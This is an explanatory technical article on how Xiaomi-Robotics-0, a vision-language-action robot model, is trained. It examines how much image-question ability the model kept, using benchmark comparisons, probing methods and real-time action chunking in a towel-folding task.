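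How strongly each kind of data affects the model's weights also depends on the size of its loss, not just the number of samples. One loss measures the probability of text and the other measures the distance between movements, and their sizes depend on easily overlooked choices. For example, a 30-step chunk for two six-jointed arms with grippers would contain 420 numbers if each joint and gripper took one. Adding up their errors instead of averaging them would make the robot loss 420 times larger. Developers usually balance such losses by multiplying each by a constant, but Cai and colleagues don't give any constants.

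Xiaomi reports both the sampling ratio and the weight on the text loss for the successor. It drew one sample from the same image-text collection for every nine recordings of movements made without a robot, and multiplied the text loss by 0.1. If Xiaomi-Robotics-0 used no such multiplier, the influence of image-text data fell by much more than its share of samples, which went from one in seven to one in ten.

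Neither the technical report nor the project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, explains why Xiaomi used one part image-text data to six parts robot data. Xiaomi compared this mix only with training that had no image-text data. That comparison can show that some image-text data is better than none, but a ratio of one to three might have preserved more of the model's earlier abilities, and one to twenty might have been enough.

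### What the head receives from the frozen backbone

Step two trains only the action head, which starts from random weights. The backbone stays frozen and supplies the action head with information from each robot sample's images and instruction. Because the backbone doesn't change, its answers to questions about images stay the same, so this step needs no image-text data.

The head gets this information through attention, the operation by which tokens in a transformer use one another's contents. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers from a token: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what a token is looking for, the key what it has to offer, and the value is the content it passes on. The network compares a token's query with all available keys by multiplying them number by number and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the results into positive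 weights that add up to 1, and the token receives the weighted average of the values:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ)V

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and ᵀ means that rows and columns swap places so that the multiplication works.

In a tiny example, an action token in the head already contains information from the word "red" in the instruction, and its query is (1, 0). The image patch showing the red brick has the key (2, 0), and the patch showing the blue brick has (0, 2). Comparing the query with each key gives 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are the bricks' horizontal positions, −0.3 and 0.5, the token receives 0.88 × (−0.3) + 0.12 × 0.5, or about −0.20, which mostly reflects the red brick's position. Real keys and values have many more numbers, and nobody assigns them meanings like these.

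The program stores the backbone's keys and values in a KV cache. The head uses its own queries to look up information in this cache, so one run of the backbone is enough for several runs of the head.

The head receives keys and values from only the last 16 layers of the backbone, presumably one backbone layer for each of its own 16. Cai and colleagues chose this smaller head to make it respond faster. If the backbone has 36 layers, the head receives nothing directly from the first 20, though their outputs feed into the later ones. Xiaomi gave up this speed advantage in the successor, whose head has as many layers as its backbone.

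The head's own input consists of the robot's state and a noisy version of the action chunk, preceded by an extra token called an attention sink. Because the softmax weights always add up to 1, a token must attend to something even when nothing is relevant. The sink lets it do so harmlessly, and Cai and colleagues report adding it to stabilise training. Within the chunk, each action can attend to earlier actions but not later ones.

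### Flow matching

The action head produces movements by flow matching, a method that trains a network to turn random noise into an action chunk in a few steps. In their survey *Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow matching the current default in the most advanced systems and credit it with smooth movements at high rates. They say that predicting the action's numbers directly is faster but best suited to adapting a model to narrow tasks.

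During training, the program takes a demonstrated chunk and blends it with noise. The head sees the blend and has to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstration. The loss is

L(θ) = ‖v_θ(o_t, l, s_t, ã, τ) − u‖²

where ã = τa + (1 − τ)ε and u = a − ε.

θ stands for the weights of the action head, the only ones that change in this step. The head receives the images o_t at timestep t and the instruction l by way of the backbone, and the robot's state s_t directly. The demonstrated chunk, a, contains T actions starting at timestep t. The noise, ε, has one random number for each number in the chunk, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. τ, which stood for a trajectory earlier, here means the flow-matching time, a number from 0 to 0.999 that sets how much of the blend is demonstration. The blend itself is ã, the noisy chunk. The head's prediction is v_θ, the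 target is u, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences between them.

Researchers call u a velocity because it is the rate at which the noisy chunk changes as τ increases. Cai and colleagues don't write out the formula for u, but it follows from the formula for ã. Xiaomi confirms the sign in the successor's report by adding the velocity at each step. Driess and colleagues use the opposite sign, ε − a, which works equally well if the robot's computer subtracts the velocity.

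If an action is a single number, with a demonstrated value of 0.8, noise of −0.4 and a time of 0.25, the noisy action is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1, and the target velocity is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the head predicts a velocity of 1.0, the loss is (1.0 − 1.2)² = 0.04. The target is 1.2 because moving at that velocity for the remaining time of 0.75 adds 0.9 to −0.1, which gives the demonstrated action of 0.8.

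When the robot is running, there is no demonstration to blend with the noise. The computer starts from pure noise at time 0, uses the head to predict a velocity, moves at that velocity for a time step of 0.2, and repeats this until the time reaches 1. If a perfect head had only this one demonstration to reproduce, a starting value of −0.4 would move to −0.16, 0.08, 0.32, 0.56 and finally 0.80.

Flow matching also solves the problem of the Lego tower. At time 0, the noise contains no information about whether to go left or right, so the best velocity the head can predict still points toward the average, 0. But as the noisy action drifts to one side, it becomes evidence about which movement it came from. At time 0.6, a noisy action of 0.34 is about 93% likely to be a blend of noise with +1 rather than −1, so the head can predict a velocity that points mostly toward +1. For an ideally trained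 head that starts from 0.5, the five steps lead to 0.40, 0.33, 0.34, 0.60 and finally 1.00. The action first moves toward the tower and then to the right, whereas from −0.5 it would end up on the left.

The choice between movements thus happens while the action is still noisy. This may be one reason Xiaomi, following earlier models, trained the model more on noisy blends. For the successor, Xiaomi gives the formula τ = 0.999(1 − u), where u is now drawn from a Beta(1.5, 1) distribution. About 65% of the training examples then contain more noise than demonstration.

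### Which step protects what

Step one determines how much the model forgets in pre-training, because step two freezes the backbone, which keeps it as it is, along with any damage already done. If Xiaomi used the same recipe for the version trained without image-text data, all of the forgetting behind that version's scores of zero happened in step one.

Step two doesn't change the full model's backbone, so any difference between its scores and those of the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct comes from step one. Mixing in image-text data limits forgetting during that step but can't rule it out, because most of each batch still trains the weights to produce better movements.

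Freezing the backbone prevents further damage from the new head. Such damage is probably a real risk for this backbone. *LabVLA (2026)* describes a laboratory robot model built on the same Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, and reports that corrections from a flow-matching head made the backbone's internal results less reliable. LabVLA's developers blocked those corrections instead of freezing the backbone.

Freezing the backbone protects its ability to answer questions, but does much less to help the head act on the answers. The head can use only the information that step one left in the keys and values. If the backbone doesn't represent how a towel is creased, step two can't teach it to. The head also learns from robot data alone, so where the recordings make the word "red" unnecessary for choosing an action, nothing in step two teaches the head to use it.

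Cai and colleagues didn't compare their recipe with one that trains both networks together on mixed data, so the benefit of freezing in this model is an inference. Xiaomi later trained the successor's backbone and head at the same time, with image-text data throughout, and describes no freezing step. The experiments in the successor's report concern robot control, so they don't show how much image understanding the newer recipe preserves.

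## How much image and language ability did the model keep?

After pre-training, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 averaged 71.0 on ten tests of image understanding, about 93% of the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct's average of 76.5. It did about as well as the original on two tests and far worse on questions about charts and school science. The version that Xiaomi trained without image-text data scored zero on all ten.

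Cai and colleagues tested the backbone before adapting the model to any particular robot. The table sorts their results by how much the score changed. The last column shows the 95% margin of error for each change, a margin that depends mainly on the number of questions.

| Test | Task | Questions | Original | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Change | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | Reason about scenes a robot might face (multiple choice) | 400 | 40.0 | 40.8 | +0.8 | ±6.8 |
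| SEED | Answer questions about details and spatial relations (multiple choice) | 14,233 | 78.8 | 78.6 | −0.2 | ±1.0 |
| POPE | Say whether an object is in the image (yes or no) | 9,000 | 89.7 | 88.5 | −1.2 | ±0.9 |
| AI2D | Understand scientific diagrams (multiple choice) | 3,088 | 81.6 | 78.7 | −2.9 | ±2.0 |
| MMBench | Answer a broad mix of image questions (multiple choice) | 4,329 | 88.7 | 84.4 | −4.3 | ±1.4 |
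| MME | Answer a broad mix of image questions (yes or no) | 2,374 | 87.1 | 81.8 | −5.3 | ±2.1 |
| MMMU | Answer university-level questions in many subjects (mostly multiple choice) | 900 | 51.7 | 46.2 | −5.5 | ±4.6 |
| TextVQA | Read writing in photographs (open answer) | 1,731 | 78.0 | 72.0 | −6.0 | ±2.9 |
| ScienceQA | Answer school science questions (multiple choice) | 2,017 | 92.7 | 79.4 | −13.3 | ±2.1 |
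| ChartQA | Answer questions about charts (open answer) | 2,500 | 76.8 | 59.2 | −17.6 | ±2.5 |
| Average | | | 76.5 | 71.0 | −5.5 | |

Xiaomi's report cites unrelated works for SEED and ChartQA. For SEED, it cites a test of language models' knowledge of plant seeds, and for ChartQA, a work on querying databases of linked facts. Xiaomi evidently used the well-known image tests of those names, since it describes SEED as a test of image-text understanding and ChartQA as a test of interpreting charts.

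### Does the model match the original?

Cai and colleagues write in their introduction that the model matches the original VLM on "several" general tests and on ERQA, but they later say that it trails slightly on most of the general tests. Xiaomi's project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, says without these qualifications that the model "matches the performance of the underlying pre-trained VLM".

Small differences between scores can be luck, because a different set of questions of the same kind would have given slightly different results. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

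√(p(1 − p) / n)

The original model's ERQA score has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 400) = 0.024, or 2.4 points. Combining the two models' standard errors gives 3.5 points for the difference between their scores, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of 6.8 points.

By this standard, the model matches the original on ERQA and SEED, and the losses on the other eight tests are larger than chance would easily explain. The margins are approximate. They are based on each score being a plain percentage of correct answers, but Cai and colleagues don't give their scoring rules. Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the true margin narrower. But POPE has many questions about the same images, so its 9,000 questions provide less evidence than 9,000 unrelated ones would, and the 1.2-point loss there is borderline.

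The gain on ERQA is three questions, 163 correct answers instead of 160. Cai and colleagues call it surprising and suggest that the image-text samples made from robot recordings improved the model's perception of such scenes. That may be true, but the difference is too small to show it. Even if only three answers changed, all from wrong to right, three random changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

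The average loss of 5.5 points depends on how much weight each test gets. More than half of it comes from ScienceQA and ChartQA, and without them the average loss would be 3.1 points. If every question counted equally, the loss would be about 3.4 points, because SEED and POPE contain more than half of the questions and their scores barely changed.

The 93% figure also somewhat overstates how much ability the model kept, because guessing earns points on many of these tests. Most MMMU questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25. The model kept 89% of the original model's MMMU score, but only about 79% of the points above 25.

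### Alibaba's scores for the same backbone

The original model's scores depend heavily on who tests it. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives Alibaba's own results for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct on five of the ten tests.

| Test | Original, tested by Alibaba | Original, tested by Xiaomi | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | 41.3 | 40.0 | 40.8 |
| MMBench | 83.9 | 88.7 | 84.4 |
| AI2D | 84.1 | 81.6 | 78.7 |
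| ChartQA | 84.6 | 76.8 | 59.2 |
| MMMU | 67.4 | 51.7 | 46.2 |

On MMMU, the two companies' results for the same model are nearly 16 points apart, three times the loss that Xiaomi measured on this test. The test conditions must have been different. Alibaba may have let the model write out its reasoning while Xiaomi asked for a short answer, but Cai and colleagues don't give their prompts. On MMBench, where Xiaomi's result is higher, Alibaba used version 1.1 and Xiaomi may have used an earlier version.

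Xiaomi's own comparison is the better guide to forgetting, as long as it gave both models the same prompts. The difference between Alibaba's 67.4 for the original model and Xiaomi-Robotics-0's 46.2 is not a sound measure of forgetting. But if Xiaomi's prompts left little room for reasoning, its comparison measured only the loss of quick answers, and the loss of longer reasoning could be larger or smaller. On ERQA, the two companies' results for the original model differ by more than the gain Xiaomi reports.

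An independent test would help settle this. Xiaomi has published the weights from before adaptation, but no outside team appears to have published scores for them on image questions.

### Finding objects

The training data included visual grounding, but none of the ten tests measures how well the model locates objects. The closest is POPE, which only tests whether a model can tell if an object is present. Its questions about absent objects cover random objects, common objects, and objects that often appear with those in the picture. The last kind is the hardest. For a photograph of a table with plates and forks, such a question might be whether there is a knife. POPE thus measures how often a model reports objects that aren't there, which researchers call hallucination.

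A model can answer such questions well without locating objects precisely. Suppose it correctly identifies a red brick on the table but places a 100-by-100-pixel box 50 pixels too far to the right. The predicted and correct boxes share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their intersection over union is 0.33, below the usual threshold of 0.5. A gripper aimed at the centre of the predicted box would close on the brick's edge.

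*Qwen3-VL Technical Report* gives the original backbone's scores on two suitable tests. The backbone scored 89.0 on RefCOCO, which requires finding the one object that a phrase describes, and 48.2 on ODinW-13, which requires finding all objects of several given types. Xiaomi doesn't report results on either test for the robot model.

The model could have become better or worse at finding objects. Robot training may have helped, because a network that has to move a gripper to a brick must represent the brick's position in some form. But only the image-text samples trained the model to write that position as coordinates. The nearly unchanged SEED score is a little reassuring, since SEED includes questions about spatial relations, such as whether the red brick is to the left of the blue one. However, picking one of four answers takes much less precision than drawing a box.

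### Answering questions about images

The model lost between 0.2 points (SEED) and 5.3 points (MME) on tests with general questions about photographs, such as what colour an object is, how many people there are or what someone is doing. "Slightly behind" is a reasonable description of these losses.

The examples in the appendix to *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* show that the model still writes fluently. It describes a wooden jetty over turquoise water in long, well-formed sentences that cover the rusted supports, the rocks on the shore and the distant beach. For a bird, it gives separate colours for the back, belly, beak and legs. When a man is holding fried food on a stick, it suggests a corn dog and supports the guess with the words "CORN DOGS" on the sign of a nearby stand. Xiaomi chose these examples, so they don't show how often the model succeeds.

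The model lost more on questions that depend on reading. Its score fell by 6.0 points on TextVQA and 17.6 on ChartQA, where the drop is equivalent to about 440 correct answers out of 2,500. Cai and colleagues praise its performance on tasks that involve reading, but their example is AI2D, where the loss was only 2.9 points. AI2D is multiple choice, whereas ChartQA requires the model to produce the number itself. Training on robot recordings also does little to preserve a network's ability to read small print, because tasks such as folding a towel don't require it.

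In the appendix, Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that the model has trouble with complex numerical reasoning on dense charts and makes small formatting errors, such as writing a number as a word instead of a digit in counting tasks. If the question is how many bars are above 50 and the expected answer is "3", a simple scoring program will reject "three" even though the count is correct.

The loss on ChartQA could therefore come from both weaker chart reading and a weaker grasp of the expected answer format. Cai and colleagues don't separate the two, but a person or another model could do so by judging the same answers by their meaning. Brief training on the answer format might repair part of the loss, but it wouldn't help a model that misreads the height of a bar.

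Xiaomi's image-text data may include training questions for four of the tests. This is less worrying because three of the four, ChartQA, ScienceQA and TextVQA, show the largest losses in the table, so any training on those questions was not enough to preserve the original scores.

The ten tests cover only part of what the original model can do. Alibaba used about sixty, including some on long documents, video and operating a computer. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* also describes the model family as able to read text in 39 languages, while researchers normally run Xiaomi's ten tests in English. All ten involve images, so they don't measure how well the robot model handles text-only conversations or questions. Abilities that neither the training mixture nor the tests covered could have declined more than these results suggest.

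### Reasoning

Cai and colleagues list three tests under reasoning. The model's score stayed the same within the margin on ERQA, but fell by 5.5 points on MMMU and 13.3 points on ScienceQA.

ERQA is the benchmark most relevant to robots. Its questions concern physical scenes, such as what would happen if a gripper moved in a certain direction. It is also hard for all the Qwen models. According to *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, scored 28.3, not much better than guessing among four options. The largest, with 235 billion, scored only 51.3. The original 4-billion-parameter model scored a modest 40.0, so keeping that ability is a good result, but there was less to lose than on ScienceQA.

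On ScienceQA, the share of wrong answers nearly tripled, from 7.3% to 20.6%. Answer format is a less obvious explanation here than on ChartQA, because the model only has to choose an option. Many of the questions require a fact that isn't in the picture, such as which material conducts heat better. The model may have forgotten some of these facts, become worse at applying them, or become less reliable at naming its choice.

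The model can still do at least some reasoning in several steps. In one appendix example, it has to compare the largest and smallest segments of a chart. It gives their values as 80 and 16, divides one by the other to get 5, and picks the option "5:1". This chart is much simpler than the dense ones on which the model fails.

### What a score of zero means

When trained without image-text data, the model scored 0.0 on every test. If the scores are plain percentages rounded to one decimal, it answered at most 17 of more than 40,000 questions correctly.

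POPE has 9,000 yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would have earned about 4,500 correct answers on that benchmark alone. The model could have got them all wrong with valid answers only by identifying the right answer each time and giving the other one. The zeros therefore mean that it had almost entirely stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise.

Taken alone, the zero on POPE could also come from a model that always answers "no". Researchers often score POPE by F1, which combines how many of a model's "yes" answers are right with how many of the present objects it finds. A model that never says "yes" has an F1 of zero. But always answering "no" would get about half the points on MME, where half of the correct answers are "no", so no single habit of this kind explains all ten zeros.

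Training on robot samples alone does nothing to keep the backbone's internal results in a form that its text output can use. These results can change until the model produces nonsense text, even if they still distinguish a red brick from a blue one. The zeros are consistent with this, but also with a model that no longer represents colour at all.

The comparison therefore shows that the model needed some image-text data to keep answering questions, but it doesn't show whether the data also preserved the model's knowledge.

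### How to tell hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

One method is to use linear probes to look for the knowledge inside the network, as Jiang and colleagues did for object names. *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) points out that probes also work on models that produce no text.

A researcher could train a probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activations of Xiaomi's zero-scoring version to predict whether some of POPE's images contain a dog, then test it on other POPE images. If a probe did as well on the robot-trained backbone as on the original, the information would still be there. Accuracy no better than chance would mean that the information was gone, or at least that a simple classifier could no longer find it. Because the probe itself learns, the researcher should also train one on a network with random weights to see how much of its success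 comes from the image alone.

Work on other models suggests that such a test could find both kinds of damage. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on the layers of VLAs to predict the correct answers to questions about everyday knowledge. The information was easiest to find in the middle layers and weaker in the upper ones. In some cases it was present even though the robot chose the wrong answer, so a model could contain information that never reaches its output. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (Kachaev, 2025) also used probes and found that ordinary training on robot actions degrades a model's internal representation of images, which means some of the information can actually be lost.

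Another method compares the whole pattern of internal activity before and after training. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) uses a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in its common linear form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

X contains the original model's internal activity, with one row per input, and Y contains the same for the trained model. The researcher first subtracts each column's average from its entries. ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, where 1 means the inputs have the same arrangement relative to one another in both models.

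In the simplest case, the activity for each input is a single number. Three inputs have the values 1, 2 and 3 in the original model. If training changes them to 11, 12 and 13, subtracting the average gives −1, 0 and 1 both times, so the CKA is 1. An output layer trained on values from 1 to 3 would fail, even though the information is intact. If training instead changes the values to 12, 11 and 12, the first and third inputs now have the same value, and the CKA is 0.

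Something like the first case happens in language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* describes a model that learned facts about made-up people and then trained only on new people. Its recall of some old facts collapsed, then partly recovered, although it never saw those facts again. During the collapse, training had shifted the model's internal activity for all the old facts in the same direction while mostly preserving the differences between them. With more training, the model slowly and permanently lost individual facts. Robot training might do the same to a VLM, but these experiments were on text.

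The method that *Generalizable VLA Finetuning* proposes for robot models kept a CKA of 0.91 with the original VLM on text tokens. No comparable figure exists for either version of Xiaomi's model.

The most direct way to test whether a model's knowledge survived is to retrain it briefly and see how much performance recovers. Zheng and colleagues saw accuracy on an old task fall from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. They then retrained the model on half of the old task's data and tested it on the other half. Good results on the second half suggest that the knowledge had survived, because memorising the first half can't produce them.

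Researchers could test this by training Xiaomi's zero-scoring version on a few hundred simple questions about everyday photographs and then giving it ScienceQA. Such questions can get the model to answer again, but they can't teach it much school science. A score near the original 92.7 would therefore show that the model had kept most of its knowledge, while a score near chance would suggest that the knowledge was lost. Xiaomi doesn't mention releasing the weights of this version, so an outside team would probably have to train its own.

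### How other robot models scored

Xiaomi gave the same ten tests to three other VLAs. π0 was trained without image-text data, while Cai and colleagues say π0.5 and MolmoAct were trained with it.

| Test | π0 | π0.5 | MolmoAct | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 40.8 |
| SEED | 0.0 | 21.5 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| POPE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 | 88.5 |
| AI2D | 0.0 | 14.4 | 72.0 | 78.7 |
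| MMBench | 0.0 | 22.1 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| MME | 0.1 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| MMMU | 0.1 | 19.9 | 38.0 | 46.2 |
| TextVQA | 1.4 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| ScienceQA | 0.0 | 28.0 | 91.1 | 79.4 |
| ChartQA | 0.0 | 0.5 | 57.1 | 59.2 |
| Average | 0.2 | 10.6 | 66.8 | 71.0 |

π0's result agrees with that of Xiaomi's own model without image-text data. The result for π0.5 seems to be evidence against mixing, since that model had image-text data and still scored close to zero on half of the tests. Its better scores, from 14.4 to 28.0, are all on multiple-choice tests, where guessing earns about 25 if there are four options. They would fit a model that often produces a letter whatever the question is.

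However, π0.5's near-zero scores may reflect an incomplete public release rather than what the model could do inside Physical Intelligence. The company notes that its published code supports only the flow-matching head, so the release doesn't officially support text output. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, a page for another version of the code, says the company did not release the part that predicts subtasks, the short written steps that the original model could produce. Cai and colleagues don't say which weights they tested or how they obtained text from them.

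The public weights include a language model, so additional code can still get text out of them. Aissi and colleagues tested π0.5 on images and found that its output contained fitting keywords, such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot", but no coherent descriptions. A test that accepts only exact answers would miss most of this remaining ability.

A community project, *pi0.5 subtask fine-tune*, trained the public π0.5 model to output subtasks, using only 100 training steps on 30 recorded attempts. The training loss fell from 3.04 to 0.23. Limited text output can evidently return quickly, but with so few attempts the model may have memorised the phrases. π0.5's scores are therefore weak evidence about whether mixing works.

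MolmoAct is the more useful comparison. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 beat it on nine tests, by margins from 1.9 points on POPE to 12.3 on MME. On ScienceQA, MolmoAct won by 11.7 points and came close to the original Qwen model's score of 92.7. A model can therefore learn to move an arm and still do very well on this test, so Xiaomi-Robotics-0's lower score wasn't inevitable.

These scores don't show which of the two models forgot less, because they started from different VLMs. MolmoAct's 57.1 on ChartQA could be far below its original VLM's score or close to it. To compare the training methods, Xiaomi would have had to test the VLM behind MolmoAct too, but it reports original scores only for the VLM behind its own model.

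## What happens to these abilities when the model is adapted to one robot?

The average of 71.0 on image questions is for the pre-trained model. The robots that took apart Lego and folded towels ran later versions, which Xiaomi had trained further on each task. This post-training uses only recordings of the target robot, with no image-text data. The technical report, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, gives no image-question scores for any post-trained version, so it is unclear how well these versions can still answer questions about what the robot's cameras see.

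### Forgetting could start again

Post-training can remove the protection that freezing the backbone provided. For a robot that pauses while its computer prepares the next action chunk, Cai and colleagues unfreeze the whole model and continue training it by flow matching, so corrections from the action head reach the backbone for the first time. For a robot that keeps moving in the meantime, they describe changes to the head but don't say whether they also train the backbone.

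The head no longer has random weights, so its corrections should do less damage than they would have at the start of its training. But the loss again measures only movements, and the recordings cover a much narrower range than before.

Post-training uses far fewer samples than pre-training, but it changes the weights at least as many times.

| | Pre-training | Post-training on Lego | Post-training on towels |
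|---|---|---|---|
| Updates to the weights | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Samples per update | 32,768 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Samples in total | 1.31 billion | 82 million | 164 million |
| Image-text data | One sample in seven during step one | None | None |

If Xiaomi used all of its own recordings at 30 timesteps a second, the model went through the Lego data about twice and the towel data almost four times. Forgetting can happen in far fewer updates than this training took. In the language-model experiment by Zheng and colleagues, accuracy on an old task collapsed within 150 updates.

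The two-weight illustration also applies to this stage. Training on both kinds of data ended at (1, 2), where both losses were zero. Suppose a new robot needs the two weights to add up to 4 instead of 3. Training on robot data alone raises both weights equally and ends at (1.5, 2.5), where the image-text loss is 0.25. The mixed training gave the network a good starting point, but once the image-text data is gone, further training can move the first weight away from 1.

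### What could limit the damage

A low learning rate, meaning a small step size, makes the weights drift more slowly. If the rate is equally low for the whole network, this helps only if training stops early, because the weights still end up at the same point, which is (1.5, 2.5) in the illustration.

Giving the backbone a lower learning rate than the head changes where training ends. If the first weight belongs to the backbone and moves a tenth as fast as the second, the network reaches the new robot's target at about (1.09, 2.91), where the image-text loss is only 0.008. Some developers use this ratio. LoongForge's *Quick Start*, a guide to a model-training framework, sets a rate of 0.00001 for the backbone of a VLA called X-VLA and a base rate of 0.0001. Another team's configuration on Hugging Face, for a robot model that uses Qwen3-VL, has the same two rates for its backbone and its action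 part. Cai and colleagues name their optimizer, AdamW, but not their learning rates.

Another option is to keep mixing in image-text data. Xiaomi did this with the successor to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which was first trained on recordings made with hand-held grippers and then adapted to robots. In the second stage, one sample in twenty was image-text data, and the loss on those samples had a weight of 0.1. This stage used about 10,000 hours of varied recordings from several kinds of robot, so the adaptation was much broader than training only on towels.

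Outsiders could measure some of the forgetting, because Xiaomi has published the pre-trained weights and five versions adapted to simulated tasks. If the adapted versions can still output text, giving all six models the same image questions would show how much each adaptation reduced the model's ability to answer them. The results might not carry over to the real robots, though, because none of the five versions was adapted to the Lego, towel or earbud tasks.

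### Twenty hours of earbuds

The code Xiaomi released on April 27 covers data processing, training and running the model, according to a condensed version of Xiaomi's article, also titled *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*. The training scripts have to set learning rates and determine which weights change, but their defaults may not match the settings used for the Lego and towel results. The condensed article lists several post-training measures, which don't include mixing in image-text data.

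Xiaomi demonstrated the code on a new task, putting wireless earbuds into their charging cases. The robot has to match the left and right earbuds to their slots and insert them with less than a millimetre of clearance. An earbud shifts when it touches the case's smooth surface, so the robot has to correct its movement quickly. After post-training on 20 hours of data, it inserted three sets in a row without a failure, according to the project page, *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*.

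Twenty hours is a twentieth of the recording time Xiaomi collected for towels. This is also Xiaomi's only real-robot result on a task that its own pre-training recordings didn't include. But three sets contain only six earbuds. A robot that succeeded with each earbud 61% of the time would get all six right in about one run in twenty, and Xiaomi doesn't say how many runs it made.

A small dataset could make forgetting milder or worse. At 30 timesteps a second, 20 hours of recordings contain about 2.2 million timesteps, so the model could go through them once in just over 1,000 updates of 2,048 samples each. The project page doesn't give the number of updates, but if Xiaomi used 40,000, as it did for Lego, the model went through the same recordings about 38 times.

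### When the model copies its own movements

A backbone that keeps all its abilities is still of little use if the action head does not draw on its output. Cai and colleagues describe how this can happen when a robot keeps moving while its computer prepares the next chunk of actions.

Computing each chunk takes 80 milliseconds, or 2.4 timesteps, so a robot that waits for the result pauses briefly each time. If the robot keeps following the old chunk instead, the new one has to fit what the arm has done in the meantime. Otherwise the arm could jerk, for example if the old chunk steers it left around a Lego tower and the new one steers it right.

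Xiaomi joins the chunks with an earlier method called training-time real-time chunking, or training RTC. Suppose the robot has carried out 20 of the 30 actions in a chunk when the computer takes new pictures and starts computing the next chunk. The robot will carry out about three more actions before the new chunk is ready. The head receives actions 21 to 24 of the old chunk as the fixed beginning of the new one, called the action prefix, and generates only the 26 actions that follow. After action 23, the robot switches to the fourth action of the new chunk, which is identical to action 24 of the old one, so the movement continues without a jump.

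The prefix also gives the head an easy way to reduce its training loss. Neighbouring actions are so similar that continuing the prefix is often nearly right, whatever the cameras show. If a red brick slips away as the gripper comes down on it, a human demonstrator would soon change course, but a head that has learned to continue the prefix keeps pushing down on the empty table. The backbone may represent the slipped brick well, but this information doesn't affect the movement.

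### How Xiaomi discourages copying

One of Xiaomi's remedies helps the head distinguish the prefix from the noisy actions it has to complete. The head encodes a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with its place in the sequence, so the attention between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. Xiaomi adds 10 to the position of every noisy action, which puts the first one 11 places from the end of the prefix instead of one.

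In a simple case, the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation, and each position adds 0.1 radians of rotation. Their dot product is cos(0.1) = 0.995 for neighbouring tokens and cos(1.1) = 0.45 for tokens 11 positions apart. Real queries and keys combine many speeds of rotation, so attention doesn't fade steadily with distance. The head can still learn to treat the two kinds of action differently.

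Before post-training, each action in the head could attend to all earlier ones. The Λ-shaped attention mask limits a noisy action to the previous w actions, along with the images, the instruction, the robot's state and the attention sink. If w is 3 and the prefix has four actions, action 5 can attend to actions 2, 3 and 4, all from the prefix. Action 7 can still attend to action 4, but actions from 8 onwards can't attend to the prefix directly. The first new actions can therefore continue the old movement smoothly, while later ones have to rely more on other information.

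The mask makes copying harder but still possible. In each of the head's 16 layers, information can move up to w places along the chunk. If w is 3, information can pass from action 4 to action 7 in one layer and from action 7 to action 10 in the next. Information from the prefix can therefore reach the end of a 30-step chunk after nine layers.

For training samples with a prefix, Xiaomi also gives more weight in the flow-matching loss to those where the model's predicted actions are further from the recorded ones. Cai and colleagues don't give the formula. If the weight were proportional to the error, nine easy samples with an error of 0.1 and one difficult sample with an error of 1.0 would give the difficult one 53% of the total weight, up from 10%. Difficult samples include moments when the movement has to change suddenly and copying fails. They also include the operator's mistakes, so the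 rule may reinforce those too.

The project page describes another remedy that is not in the technical report. During training, Xiaomi randomly hides some of the prefix actions but always leaves the last few visible, because the head needs them for a smooth transition. It is unclear whether the models in the report's experiments were trained this way, but they were trained with prefixes of zero to six actions. If Xiaomi used all seven lengths equally often, one training sample in seven had no prefix to copy.

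### Folding towels

Xiaomi compared four models on its real robots. With the complete Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which included the remedies against copying, the robot kept moving while the model computed. A second version also kept the robot moving but used plain training RTC. With a third version and with π0.5, the robot waited between chunks. Xiaomi adapted π0.5 to the same tasks using Physical Intelligence's code.

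In the towel task, the robot had to take a towel from a tray, flatten it, fold it in half twice and put it aside. Each model worked for two continuous 30-minute runs with a set of six different towels, and an attempt that took more than two minutes counted as a failure. The complete model folded 1.2 towels a minute, while the other three each folded about 1.0. Two runs per model are too few to show how much the speed varies between runs.

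Pauses could explain some of the difference between the complete model and the version that waited. If that version carried out all 30 actions before each pause, it needed about 8% more time for the same movements. The pauses would account for the whole difference only if it stopped after every 12 actions. The report doesn't give the number of actions between pauses.

The version with plain training RTC had no such pauses, so something else must have made it slower. It often grasped several layers of a towel at once, so flinging the towel didn't flatten it. The robot then repeated the fling instead of letting go and taking a new grip. Cai and colleagues attribute this repetition to copying and report that the complete model avoids such loops.

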